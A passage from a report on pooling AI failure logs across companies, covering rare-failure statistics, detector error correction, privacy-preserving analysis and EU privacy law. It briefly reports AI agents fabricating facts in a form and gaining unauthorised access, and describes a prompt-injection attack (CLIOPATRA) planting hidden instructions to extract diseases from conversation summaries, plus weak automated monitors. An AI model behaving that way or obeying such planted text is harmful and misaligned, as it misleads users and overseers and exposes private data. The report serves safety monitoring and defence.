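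These methods need no other company's data, and they are probably the better choice for a known danger, such as instructions for making a poison. But someone has to name a failure before testing for it, and the forecasts assume that the test prompts resemble real use. If a customer's order system reports "success" after an agent cancels the wrong order, the developer would not find the error, because it does not have that system.

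### Which failures companies have in common

The calculation above assumed the same failure rate for all three companies. If only Company A's model has the fault, the other 180 million sessions add no cases. The pool would still contain 0.4 cases on average, and dividing by the total number of sessions would give a rate of one in 500 million, a tenth of the rate Company A's customers face. A month with no cases would be even more misleading, because it would seem to put every company's rate below one in 67 million when Company A's could be as high as one in 6.7 million.

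The value of a pool depends on how many failures have a shared cause. Tools are the most likely shared cause. If agents at six companies use the same order system, and its messages don't make clear which order they refer to, all six can cancel the wrong order, whichever model they run. Attack methods can also work across models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange methods for getting around safeguards, which would be of little use if each method worked against only one company's model.

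Shared training data is a more speculative cause. Developers train on much of the same public text, so their models may well pick up the same errors, but two models can also make the same mistake for unrelated reasons. To tell which happened, an analyst would need to know what both models were trained on, and developers seldom publish that in detail.

Deployers that rent the same version of the same model have the most in common. A bank, a shop and a clinic may each see a small part of that version's use, and pooling their sessions is close to the simple sum in the table.

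Other failures are specific to one product. If a shop sets its agent's refund limit too high, or a bank gives its agent contradictory standing instructions, other companies' logs won't explain the problem. Many failures will be partly specific and partly general. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came out of Anthropic's own test, so another company might never see the same event, but the model's tendency to fill in a form with made-up facts could be much more general.

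A steward could sort many of these cases as ASIAS sorted the terrain warnings, by checking whether the failures share a tool or a model. If a failure occurs with several models whenever agents use a certain tool, the tool is the likely cause, but if it occurs with one model across many tools, the developer should examine the model. The unauthorised access that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed seems not to be limited to one developer. It is unclear what proportion of all failures are shared across developers, and finding out would take data from several companies.

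### What to count failures against

The unit of exposure can change which deployment looks safer. Suppose a chat assistant fails once in 10,000 replies and a typical conversation has five replies. An agent that works on its own all day makes 2,000 tool calls per task and fails once in 100 tasks. The agent's failure rate is 20 times lower than the assistant's per step (a reply or a tool call), but 20 times higher per conversation or task.

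Both figures are correct, but the more useful denominator is usually the number of chances the failure had to happen. For wrongly deleted files, that would be the number of tool calls that could delete something, and for bad medical advice, the number of conversations about health. Counting these is more work for contributors than counting sessions, because someone has to classify the tool calls and the topics.

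Event counts can also mislead, because one attacker who tries the same trick 500 times produces 500 events with a single cause. The Poisson formula assumes independent events, so it would make these look like overwhelming evidence of a widespread problem. A steward would do better to count accounts or causes. If developers and deployers both contribute, the steward would also have to recognise when a shop's record and a developer's record describe the same session, to avoid counting one wrong cancellation twice.

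Even with a sensible unit, overall failure rates are hard to compare because companies' customers do different things. In the invented figures below, Company B has a lower failure rate than Company A for both short questions and agent tasks. But its overall rate is nearly five times Company A's, because most of its customers use it for agent tasks, which are harder.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
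| Short questions | 180 failures in 900,000 (2 per 10,000) | 20 failures in 200,000 (1 per 10,000) |
| Agent tasks | 500 failures in 100,000 (50 per 10,000) | 3,200 failures in 800,000 (40 per 10,000) |
| All use | 680 failures in 1,000,000 (6.8 per 10,000) | 3,220 failures in 1,000,000 (32.2 per 10,000) |

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The steward can avoid it by comparing the companies' failure rates on each type of task separately. If it wants a single figure for each company, it can apply each company's rates to the same mix of tasks. Using the two companies' combined mix of 55% short questions and 45% agent tasks, Company A would have 23.6 failures per 10,000 and Company B would have 18.6.

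"Agent tasks" still combines the work of professional programmers with that of people who have never written code, so the steward will want finer groups, and each finer group will contain fewer failures. Four expected cases spread evenly over 20 kinds of task leave 0.2 in each, which removes the advantage of pooling. For the rarest failures, it makes more sense for the steward to check whether the same failure has happened twice anywhere in the pooled logs. Rates by company and task should be kept for failures common enough that each group still has cases to compare.

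### Detectors that disagree

Companies find most failures with automated detectors, which vary in accuracy. Suppose two companies both have a true failure rate of 0.1% of sessions. Company A's detector catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of good sessions. Company B's detector catches 60% of failures and raises a false alarm on 0.01% of good sessions.

| Per million sessions, including 1,000 failures | Company A | Company B |
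|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 900 | 600 |
| False alarms | 999 | 100 |
| Total flagged | 1,899 | 700 |
| Reported rate | 0.19% | 0.07% |

Company A appears to fail almost three times as often, although the companies differ only in their detectors. More than half of Company A's flags are false alarms. Publishing the raw figures would penalize it for using the detector that catches more failures.

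The Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, corrects the distortion. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good sessions it flags.

True rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

- Company A: (0.1899% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) = 0.1%
- Company B: (0.06999% − 0.01%) ÷ (60% − 0.01%) = 0.1%

To use it, each company needs a sample of sessions that people have labelled as failures or fine. The failures give the sensitivity and the good sessions give the false-alarm rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much uncertainty the labelled sample adds when one language model grades another's answers. In one of its examples, about 200 labelled answers were enough for a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. That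 precision is adequate for exam scores, but it could not distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 5%.

For rare failures, nearly all the uncertainty in the corrected failure rate comes from the false-alarm rate. If reviewers labelled 10,000 good sessions from Company A, they would expect the detector to have flagged 10, but by chance it could easily have flagged 4 or 16. The corrected failure rate could then range from about 0.03% to 0.17%. With 100,000 good sessions, the range would shrink to between 0.08% and 0.12%, but few companies would pay reviewers to label that many.

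Reviewing the flags themselves takes much less work. If Company A's staff read a random 500 of the 1,899 flagged sessions and found that 47% were real failures, they could estimate that the detector had caught about 900 failures. Dividing by the 90% sensitivity puts the total at 1,000, give or take about 90. They would have to repeat the review regularly, because the share of flags that are correct changes with the failure rate. Lee and colleagues make the same point about methods that depend on this share, and favour the Rogan–Gladen formula because it stays accurate when failures are more or less common than in the labelled sample.

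The remaining quantity, sensitivity, is hard to measure from live traffic. Company A's detector missed 100 failures among the 998,101 sessions it did not flag, so reviewers who read 10,000 of those sessions at random would find about one. The steward could instead assemble a shared test set of 500 recorded failures, agree with contributors that they are failures, and run them through every company's detector. Company A's detector would catch 90% of them, give or take about three percentage points, and Company B's would catch 60%, give or take about four. The steward would have to keep the cases secret and replace them from time to time, or companies would tune their detectors to pass.

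Test cases help only if the detector is as accurate on them as on real sessions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that one labelled set can serve several models only if the detector's error rates are the same on each. It also notes that the correction becomes unstable when the detector's sensitivity is barely above its false-alarm rate, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) adds that a sample chosen for convenience misleads if the detector makes more errors on high-risk material, and recommends drawing the labelled items by the same random procedure as the data. Shared test cases are not drawn that way, so a careful steward would use them to compare detectors and also ask each company for a random sample of its own sessions.

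*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that checked the work of transaction agents in live use and caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. In one part of the study it reported no defects at all, but a reported rate of zero from such a checker puts no limit on the true rate. The 3/n rule also assumes that the detector catches every failure. The bound rises to 15/n if the detector's sensitivity is 20%, and the rule gives no bound if the sensitivity is unknown.

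A correction also cannot recover what the record left out. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, searched all 5,018,079 Texas police crash narratives from 2017 to 2025 for crashes involving a pregnant person, which the crash forms have no box for. A keyword screen picked out 6,840 narratives, and a model confirmed 5,333. After people checked a sample, the researchers corrected for errors in both steps, which raised the count by 2.5% to 5,467 crashes. But judging from birth statistics, the narratives mentioned only about 3% of the pregnant drivers in crashes. Officers were far more likely to note a pregnancy when the driver was hurt. AI logs probably have a similar gap, since people complain about the failures that cause them trouble.

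### Common categories, and what the airlines' data looked like

Contributors have to agree on what they are counting before anyone can correct the counts. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that the two main public collections of AI incidents are hard to compare because they define harm differently and record different details. They also report that many American states adopted a national list of serious hospital events but added, removed or reworded items. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary scheme received 176 from the same state over a similar period. This gap is evidence against relying on voluntary reports, as Dixon and Frase argue. But the voluntary scheme also used a narrower definition, limited to death, permanent harm and severe temporary harm, and the counts alone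 cannot separate the effect of voluntary reporting from the effect of the definition.

ASIAS had the same problem with the airlines' crew reports. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, airlines sorted their reports into inconsistent categories, and crews gave important details such as the location in free text. MITRE itself transcribed the reports into a common set of categories, used automatic classifiers to relabel them consistently and extracted the locations from the text. It treated the reports only as "indicators of potential risk", to read alongside data that did not depend on voluntary reporting. An AI steward could relabel event records in the same way if contributors sent enough detail for someone to judge the label.

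Failed sensors and faulty transmissions left gaps in the flight-recorder data that MITRE could not repair. One airline also captured only about 60 to 75% of its data each month because it lacked maintenance staff to download the rest. MITRE could spot such problems and let airlines compare their data quality with that of other members, but it could only ask them to improve. Random gaps do little harm if analysts count only the flights they have data for, but gaps in AI logs may not be random. Sessions that crash halfway may be the most likely both to contain a failure and to leave an incomplete trace.

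The recorder data lacked some aircraft types, including small propeller aircraft such as the Saab 340 and the Beech 1900, and millions more flights by large jets would not have filled that gap. Most of the airlines submitted pilot reports, but only four submitted cabin crew reports. Mwendwa warns that data from large contributors can also drown out data from small ones, and that this is harder to notice when the data stay on each contributor's machines.

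Merging data still takes a lot of work, even for airlines. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) notes that recorders may use different formats or units and that airlines' reporting programmes may ask different questions, so analysts must choose carefully what to combine. The earlier *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022) suggests that it may be better for data owners to analyse their own data using common methods and share the results. For AI companies, a common method could be a rule about what the agent did, such as "deleted a file outside the folder the user named". Airlines already work this way when they flag flights that exceed a set speed or angle. Two companies that apply the same rule to their own traces can compare the results without first reconciling their detectors, but only for failures simple enough to put into a rule.

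Without any of this, a steward can still follow each company's trend. If the true failure rate at both companies in the detector example doubled to 0.2%, Company A's reported rate would rise from 0.19% to 0.28% and Company B's from 0.07% to 0.13%. Both reported rates understate the increase, but both rise, and a rise at several companies in the same week would be good reason to look for a shared cause. A company's earlier and later rates are no longer comparable if it changes its detector when it changes its model, which is a natural time to do so. Running the old and new detectors on the same sessions for a few weeks would show how much of the change came from the detector.

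## Analysing logs without handing over conversations

A steward could count common failures across companies without receiving any conversations. Rare failures would be harder to count, because a method that hides each person's data also tends to hide a failure that affected only four people. The possible designs differ mainly in what data leaves the company, a choice airlines also faced about 20 years ago.

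### NASA's distributed archives

In 2004 a committee of airline, union and FAA representatives asked NASA to build a pool in which each airline's data would stay on its own premises. *Voluntary Aviation Safety Information-Sharing Process* (Chidester, 2007), a report for the FAA, checks the finished system against the committee's request.

Each airline had a server in its own building for flight-recorder data, crew reports or both. The airline removed identifying details and copied the records to that server. A flight's record kept the instrument readings, the month, the airports and runways, and the aircraft model. When the committee approved a question, a central server at NASA's Ames research centre sent the search to every airline's server. Each server ran the search and returned its results, which the central server combined. An airline could compare the combined result with its own.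 Its server also logged every search of its data so that the airline could review them.

The airlines and unions had reasons to keep the records themselves. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they spent about ten years working out legal protections with the FAA before it issued its guidance on flight-data programmes in 2004. Lopez reported in *Flight International* that the FAA's head, Jane Garvey, had promised not to use the data for enforcement "except in egregious cases". Pilots might well have worried about who would decide which cases were egregious. That worry matters less if the FAA never holds the records, which probably explains the design better than any technical reason does.

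Crew reports had extra protection. A search failed if fewer than three airlines appeared in the results. An analyst could select flights by origin or by destination but not by both, since a pair of airports can identify a single airline.

Analysts could still see more than statistics in the archives. From the central server, they could read the pilots' own account of an event or open the instrument readings of a single flight, though the flight file stayed on the airline's server. A promise that data will never leave a company's premises therefore doesn't by itself stop outsiders from reading it, and an AI company that made one would also have to specify who could view the data.

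By the end of April 2006 the system held more than 200,000 flights from five airlines and about 4,500 crew reports. Much of the work went into formats, because the industry had no standard way to exchange either kind of record. The government paid for the servers, software and network during the trial. According to NASA's short history of the programme, *ASIAS*, the two archives became key sources for the later pool.

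### Why conversations are harder to de-identify

A flight record consists of fixed fields, so someone can decide once which fields might reveal the crew or the airline and delete them from every record. NASA has published three years of detailed recordings from one type of regional jet, with nothing in them that points to a particular airline or manufacturer.

A conversation has no such list. Suppose the online shop's customer wrote, "I need the lamp by Saturday, when my sister reopens the lighthouse café." Software that deletes names, addresses and order numbers would leave this sentence unchanged, but a local newspaper may have covered the reopening, and its report could help someone identify the customer.

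Language models have made that kind of search cheap. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to a model that could search the web. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. The researchers also tried to identify scientists from redacted interviews that Anthropic had published. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the model identified nine correctly, judging by the researchers' own checks.

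Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's collection, which also covers other occupations, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. To measure success more exactly, they generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people whose identities they knew. The best models identified the person in 47% to 48% of them. Masking names did little to prevent identification, as at least one model still succeeded on 85.3% of a sample of transcripts the models had already identified. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the average success rate, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

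Both groups tested people who were fairly easy to find. The Hacker News users had published their own identities, and the artificial interviews drew on people who had introduced themselves on Reddit with links to their websites. The 3.4% rate is probably a better guide to ordinary text, and a refund request usually reveals less than an interview about someone's work. But even a tenth of that rate would expose 3,400 conversations in a pool of a million. An attacker could also tell which matches to trust, because the strongest models' high-confidence matches were right 89% to 97% of the time.

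### A central archive

The table shows the main designs. Companies could combine them, for example by sending event records to an archive and keeping conversations at home.

| Design | What leaves the company | What the steward sees |
|---|---|---|
| Central archive | Copies of de-identified records | Everything in those records |
| Vetted query | Results | Each company's results |
| Encrypted addition | Scrambled pieces of each count | The total |
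| Sealed hardware | Encrypted records | Results that an approved program releases |

With a central archive, each company removes identifying details from its logs and sends the steward a copy. Analysts can then search freely and run the same failure detector on every company's sessions, which avoids most of the problems caused by detectors that disagree.

Users and companies have to trust the steward's staff, security and de-identification. If the archive leaks, nobody can remove the details that a newer model could use to re-identify people. An archive seems reasonable for event records with fixed fields and no free text, but the re-identification results are a strong argument against archiving conversations.

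### Sending the question to the companies

The steward could instead send its analysis to the data, as NASA did. *IEEE P2795 “Sharing High-Assurance Analytics in Remote Environments” (SHARE) Standards Working Group* (Rieser, 2024) describes a draft standard for this, which grew out of work on sharing medical analyses between hospitals. Rieser, an engineer at MITRE, chairs the working group. The organisation with a question first asks the others what data and computing capacity they have. It then sends them a vetted analysis, and they return only the output.

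A steward for AI logs would have to trust each company to search its complete records and report the result honestly, and the companies would have to trust whoever vetted the questions.

The answers to two harmless questions can reveal one company's figures when combined. If all contributors together report 412 complaints about medical agents, and all except Company 14 report 409, then Company 14 reported three. Percentages can also reveal figures that were meant to be hidden. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the company suppressed the remaining category for being too small, readers can work out that it contains one conversation. Someone therefore has to check each new answer against all the earlier ones.

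Anthropic tried something close to this design in 2026, though only with its own data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic ran the questions on its own servers and gave the researchers categories and totals without sharing the conversations.

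The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that they could read. Some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories when Anthropic applied them to Claude's users, and these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the original conversations. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had misled the model. It also found the pilot slow and costly to run, even with only three groups and one company involved.

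A steward would need more than the pilot offered. The samples left out business subscribers and customers who build on Anthropic's models, so they would not have included an agent like the shop's. Anthropic also withheld or edited categories that described how users had got around its safeguards. That is sensible before publication, but a steward studying attacks on safeguards would need those categories.

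### How Clio summarises conversations

The pilot uses Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Clio* (2024), and it is the best documented of the systems AI companies use to summarise conversations automatically. It works in five steps.

1. **Extraction.** A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants, while leaving out personal details. For the lamp, the answer might be "refund for a damaged item and cancellation of another order".
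2. **Clustering.** Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers.
3. **Minimum size.** The system drops groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. **Description.** A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short summary.
5. **Privacy check.** A model scores each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy, and the system removes those that score 1 or 2.

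The Clio paper's main accuracy figure, as Empirical Economics of AI summarises it, is 94% for reconstructing the mix of topics in artificial data. Tamkin and colleagues checked results by hand and found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description. Both figures concern topics. The paper did not test Clio on questions that require judging the model's behaviour, the kind a safety steward would care about most.

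Anthropic warns that the descriptions tend to exaggerate. Ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice", and a model that has to name a problem in every conversation will do so even when there is none. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. Anthropic therefore advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead. A steward could use a tool like Clio to discover a kind of failure that nobody had named, then define it and have every company count how often it occurs.

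### An attack on the summaries

Clio's privacy depends on language models following instructions, and anyone who uses the chatbot can feed text to those models. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio and planted conversations containing hidden instructions for it. Their targets were artificial medical conversations mixed in with 1,000 real ones. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract the disease from up to 65% of the targets, with nearly 100% precision.

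The 65% came from a copy that ran on Qwen models. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had designed the instructions, the share was 17%. It fell to 2% in a test with 100,000 conversations, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. The automated privacy check did badly throughout, and flagged none of the 163 summaries from which the attack had extracted a disease.

Anthropic had commissioned its own test from a laboratory at Imperial College London, whose researchers spent two weeks on the pilot's results and could not identify any user. It considers planted conversations impractical, because outsiders do not know the dates or the questions of a study until it is over, and few of their conversations would survive random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people they know, could have that information, and that the Imperial test did not cover such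 an attacker. (Kairouz also helped to design Urania, a competing system from Google.)

Anthropic's answer is fairly convincing for a single study with secret dates. It would be less convincing for a pool that collected data all year, since an attacker would not have to guess the dates. The pool's size would help, but people at many companies would know the questions being studied.

Preset categories would leave less room for manipulation. Annamalai and colleagues describe OpenAI's system as sorting conversations with fixed labels and publishing only results that combine 100 users. They suspect other attacks would work on it but did not try any.

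### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal about any one person. The steward adds random noise to the result, enough that the same figure could easily have come out if that person's records had been missing. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition:

P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ E) + δ

M is the procedure that calculates the result and adds the noise. The datasets x and x′ are identical except that one lacks the records of one protected unit, which may be a conversation, a person or a company. E is any set of possible results. The privacy parameter ε limits how far apart the two probabilities can be, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. δ allows for rare exceptions and is zero in the example below.

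Suppose the steward wants to publish how many times agents cancelled the wrong order last month. It counts at most five events per user, so one user can change the total by no more than five. It then adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the curve is the cap divided by the privacy parameter ε. With ε = 1, the scale is 5 and the standard deviation is √2 times that, or about 7. Adding or removing one user's records then changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e (about 2.7).

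| True count | Noise (standard deviation) as a share of the count | Range of 95% of published figures |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.8% | 385 to 415 |
| 40 | 18% | 25 to 55 |
| 4 | 177% | −11 to 19 |

The noise hardly affects the count of 400, but it makes the count of 4 unreliable. There is a 22% chance that it turns a true count of 4 into zero or less, and the same chance that it gives a failure that never happened a count of 4 or more.

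Each additional published figure also weakens the privacy guarantee. If the steward publishes ten figures about the same users with ε = 1 for each, the total ε can reach 10, and one probability could then be about 22,000 times the other. To keep the total at 1, the steward would have to use ε = 0.1 for each figure, which would raise the standard deviation to 71.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on whether it covers one conversation or all of a person's conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people had used Google's Gemini to make or edit images. The total ε was at most 0.04, which is very strict. The paper could still describe what people used the tool for, but the noise prevented precise comparisons of the language in different kinds of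 request. The guarantee covered each conversation separately, so for someone with 100 conversations in the data, the limit on ε adds up to 4 and the permitted ratio rises from 1.04 to about 55.

If three companies each count up to five events per user, the pool could count up to 15 from someone who uses all three companies' products. Preventing this would require linking that person's accounts, which would itself intrude on their privacy. Noise that hides one user's contribution is also too small to hide a company's. If one company can contribute 1,000 events, hiding whether it took part would require noise with a standard deviation of about 1,400. Companies that want to conceal their failure rates from one another will need contracts as well as noise.

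Urania applies differential privacy to Clio-style summaries. A model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a preset list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts and the group sizes. Another model then writes each summary from the top keywords alone, so a hidden instruction in a conversation never reaches it. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version with very weak privacy settings (ε = 25), the precision of their attack fell from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the models.

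Adding noise to protect privacy reduces detail. Urania's summaries cover fewer topics than those of a system without noise. *SHIP* (2026), which compares five differentially private methods, notes that earlier work mostly counts one attribute at a time. A steward often needs counts for combinations, such as failures for each pairing of tool and model, and these counts are smaller, so the noise distorts them more.

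### Adding counts that nobody can read

Companies can hide their individual figures from the steward if it needs only a total. In one form of secure aggregation, each company splits its count into two numbers that look random and sends one to each of two servers run by different organisations. In the invented example below, three companies had 40, 10 and 25 failures.

| | Failures | Sent to server 1 | Sent to server 2 |
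|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 40 | 713 | −673 |
| Company B | 10 | −288 | 298 |
| Company C | 25 | 94 | −69 |
| Sum | 75 | 519 | −444 |

Each server publishes its sum, and 519 − 444 gives the total, 75. Neither server can work out any company's count from the numbers it received. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which each number alone reveals nothing about the count. The companies can total their tasks in the same way, so the steward can calculate a failure rate for the whole group.

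The companies have to trust that the two servers' operators will not share their data with each other. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, warn that such systems are also vulnerable to fake contributors. Someone who controls Companies B and C can subtract their counts from the total to get Company A's. With only two real contributors, each can always work out the other's count.

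The steward has to trust the figures, because it could not tell if Company B had typed 1,000 instead of 10 or had used a detector that misses most failures. Companies would have to correct for their detectors' errors before splitting their counts. The method also works only for a question that everyone agreed on beforehand, so it suits a hazard that the contributors already know and want to track from month to month.

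### Hardware that its operator cannot look into

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's operator cannot read. The processor can also prove to outsiders which program is running. Cheu and colleagues describe a system Google uses to analyse data from people's devices with this technology.

A device encrypts its data and attaches a policy that names the programs allowed to process it. A key service, itself in sealed hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs. One of them may be a language model that turns each text into a few structured answers. Another adds up the answers and applies differential privacy before releasing any result. The programs' code is open, and a public log records the approved versions and policies, so outsiders can check what the system is able to do with the data.

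In a pool, companies would take the place of the devices. Unlike a vetted query or encrypted addition, this design would let the steward run the same detector over every company's conversations without its staff seeing any of them or having to rely on each company's honesty. In theory, it looks like the most promising design for free text.

The contributors would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that it is not working with the operator. They would also need someone competent to read the code, because sealed hardware will run even a program that leaks data. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not yet protect against side channels, which are clues such as the length of an encrypted file or the time a program takes. If a detector behaves oddly on one company's logs, the steward's analysts cannot open a few sessions to find out why.

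Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that Google now uses a similar system to train models for its Android keyboard. Both systems handle data from one company's products, so neither has required rival companies to agree on the code.

### Failures too rare to count

A pool is meant to catch failures too rare for one company to recognise. But the noise added to protect privacy obscures a count of four, and a minimum group size removes it. NASA's rule for crew reports would also have blocked a search that found a failure at only two airlines.

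A tighter cap of one event per user would help a little. It would cut the standard deviation of the noise from 7 to 1.4, and a failure that never happened would have less than a 1% chance of a published count of 4 or higher. But a steward tracking 1,000 kinds of failure could still see about nine such false alarms each time it published. Even a correct count of 4 would not show what had gone wrong.

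Rare, severe failures therefore need a separate process, in which people read the cases under an agreement. Suppose a hospital discovers that an agent deleted a patient's appointments after a tool wrongly reported them as duplicates. The hospital sends the steward a description without the patient's details. The steward turns it into a search for the same tool and sequence of steps, which the other contributors run on their own logs. A company that finds a match would have to preserve the session immediately, since it might otherwise delete it within 30 days. Companies that find no match should report that too, along with the number of sessions they searched.

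Named analysts could then read the matching sessions on the companies' own systems, much as NASA's analysts read pilots' accounts, and each company would log which sessions they opened. When a study ended, NASA's tool for crew reports kept the searches and summaries but removed the data behind them. An AI steward could do the same. The people in the few conversations that analysts read would no longer be hidden among many others, and privacy law partly determines whether a company may allow that without asking them.

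## Privacy law and user conversations

Privacy law makes it hard for a company to send conversations to a steward, even with the names removed, and fairly easy to send counts. In Europe, the rules on health data and other sensitive information are the biggest obstacle. In the United States, much depends on whether a 1986 law on stored messages covers chatbots, which lawyers still dispute.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines. It takes 100,000 conversations from European users, deletes names, addresses and account numbers, gives each conversation a random code and sends the batch to a steward in the United States. The developer keeps the table that links codes to accounts so it can find a conversation again if the steward discovers something serious. In one conversation, a woman asks whether she can take a new antidepressant with her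 epilepsy tablets, and mentions that she has just become the first woman to run her town's fire brigade.

### Whether the records are still personal data

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, applies to information about a person who has been or could be identified, but not to anonymous information. The developer's batch is "pseudonymised", meaning that linking it to people requires extra information (here the table of codes) that the developer keeps separately.

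The leading ruling on such data is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español for comments. It gave each comment a random code and sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the agency could link the codes to names. Five complaints followed because the agency had not told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

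The Court held that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The comments were personal data for the agency, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could not undo the coding or identify the commenters by other means, such as cross-checking against other information. According to Stalla-Bourdillon's *Between nuance and caution*, the Court had not previously addressed this question in these terms. The Court did not decide whether Deloitte could in fact have identified anyone.

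The steward in the example has no table of codes, but it has the sentence about the fire brigade, which an analyst or a language model could use to find the woman.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* in July 2026. Under the draft, data can count as anonymous if the chance of identifying someone is insignificant in practice, even if it is not zero. A contract that forbids the steward to re-identify people does not count as a legal ban, because the parties can revise or ignore it. The Board also expects AI agents to make re-identification faster and cheaper. If one person in a batch of logs remains identifiable, the company must treat the whole batch as personal data unless it handles that person's records separately. The draft discounts attacks that identify some people correctly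 but leave the attacker unable to tell which matches are right. That will not help much here, because the best models' confident matches are usually correct.

The steward should therefore assume that the conversations are personal data in its hands too.

The GDPR's definition of personal data may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks in the GDPR's text. Under one amendment, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person. The member states rejected this change. Their negotiating position, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize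 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The privacy campaign group noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments in the Parliament in its *Ranking*. Even the Commission's version would probably not have exempted this batch, because the steward could identify the fire chief by itself.

### The controller and the legal ground

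European law puts most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor only follows the controller's instructions. In one example from the European Data Protection Board, an agency analyses customer records for a retailer as its processor. The records count as personal data for the agency because the retailer can identify the customers. In another, a research institute receives coded patient records from a hospital and chooses its own research questions, so regulators would judge whether the records are personal data by whether the institute itself can identify the patients.

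A steward modelled on ASIAS would fall between these examples, because contributors would sit on the board that approves each analysis. The Court of Justice has held that an organisation can be a joint controller without having access to the data if it helps decide what they are used for. Contributors might therefore share responsibility for the data of one another's users. Such a board helped airlines and unions trust ASIAS, but in Europe it would complicate the legal position. The position would be simpler if the steward chose its own questions, but the companies would have to give up their veto.

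Each controller needs a legal ground. The most likely one for a pool is "legitimate interests". To rely on it, the company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that users' interests do not outweigh it.

Preventing dangerous medical advice should pass the first test easily. The second is harder to pass because the steward could instead send its questions to the developer's servers and receive only totals. The company would have to explain why totals were not enough. It could do so convincingly if the steward were looking for failures that nobody had yet named, but not if the steward wanted a monthly failure rate.

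Few people who ask a chatbot about their medication expect an outside organisation to read the conversation, which would weigh against the company in the final balancing test. Strict limits on access would weigh in its favour, and the EDPB also gives credit for anonymising data immediately and deleting the originals. Users also have a right to object, so the developer would have to remove objectors' conversations before sending the batch, or use its lookup table to find them afterwards.

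Users typed their questions to get answers, so the company also has to consider whether pooling is compatible with that purpose. Article 6 of the GDPR requires it to take into account the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for users and the safeguards. Checking its own chatbot for bad advice is close to the original purpose, but giving the conversations to a body that also works for its competitors is further from it.

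Reusing conversations for research is easier to justify, since the GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible with the purpose the data was collected for if suitable safeguards are in place. The EDPB's draft guidance from April 2026 lists safeguards that include secure processing environments and confidentiality arrangements, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*. A steward's work might well qualify as research if it investigated new kinds of failure and published its methods, but sending each company a monthly benchmark would look more like quality control.

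### Health details

Even if the developer has a legal ground, Article 9 separately forbids it to use data about matters such as health, religion, politics and sexual orientation unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of those exceptions.

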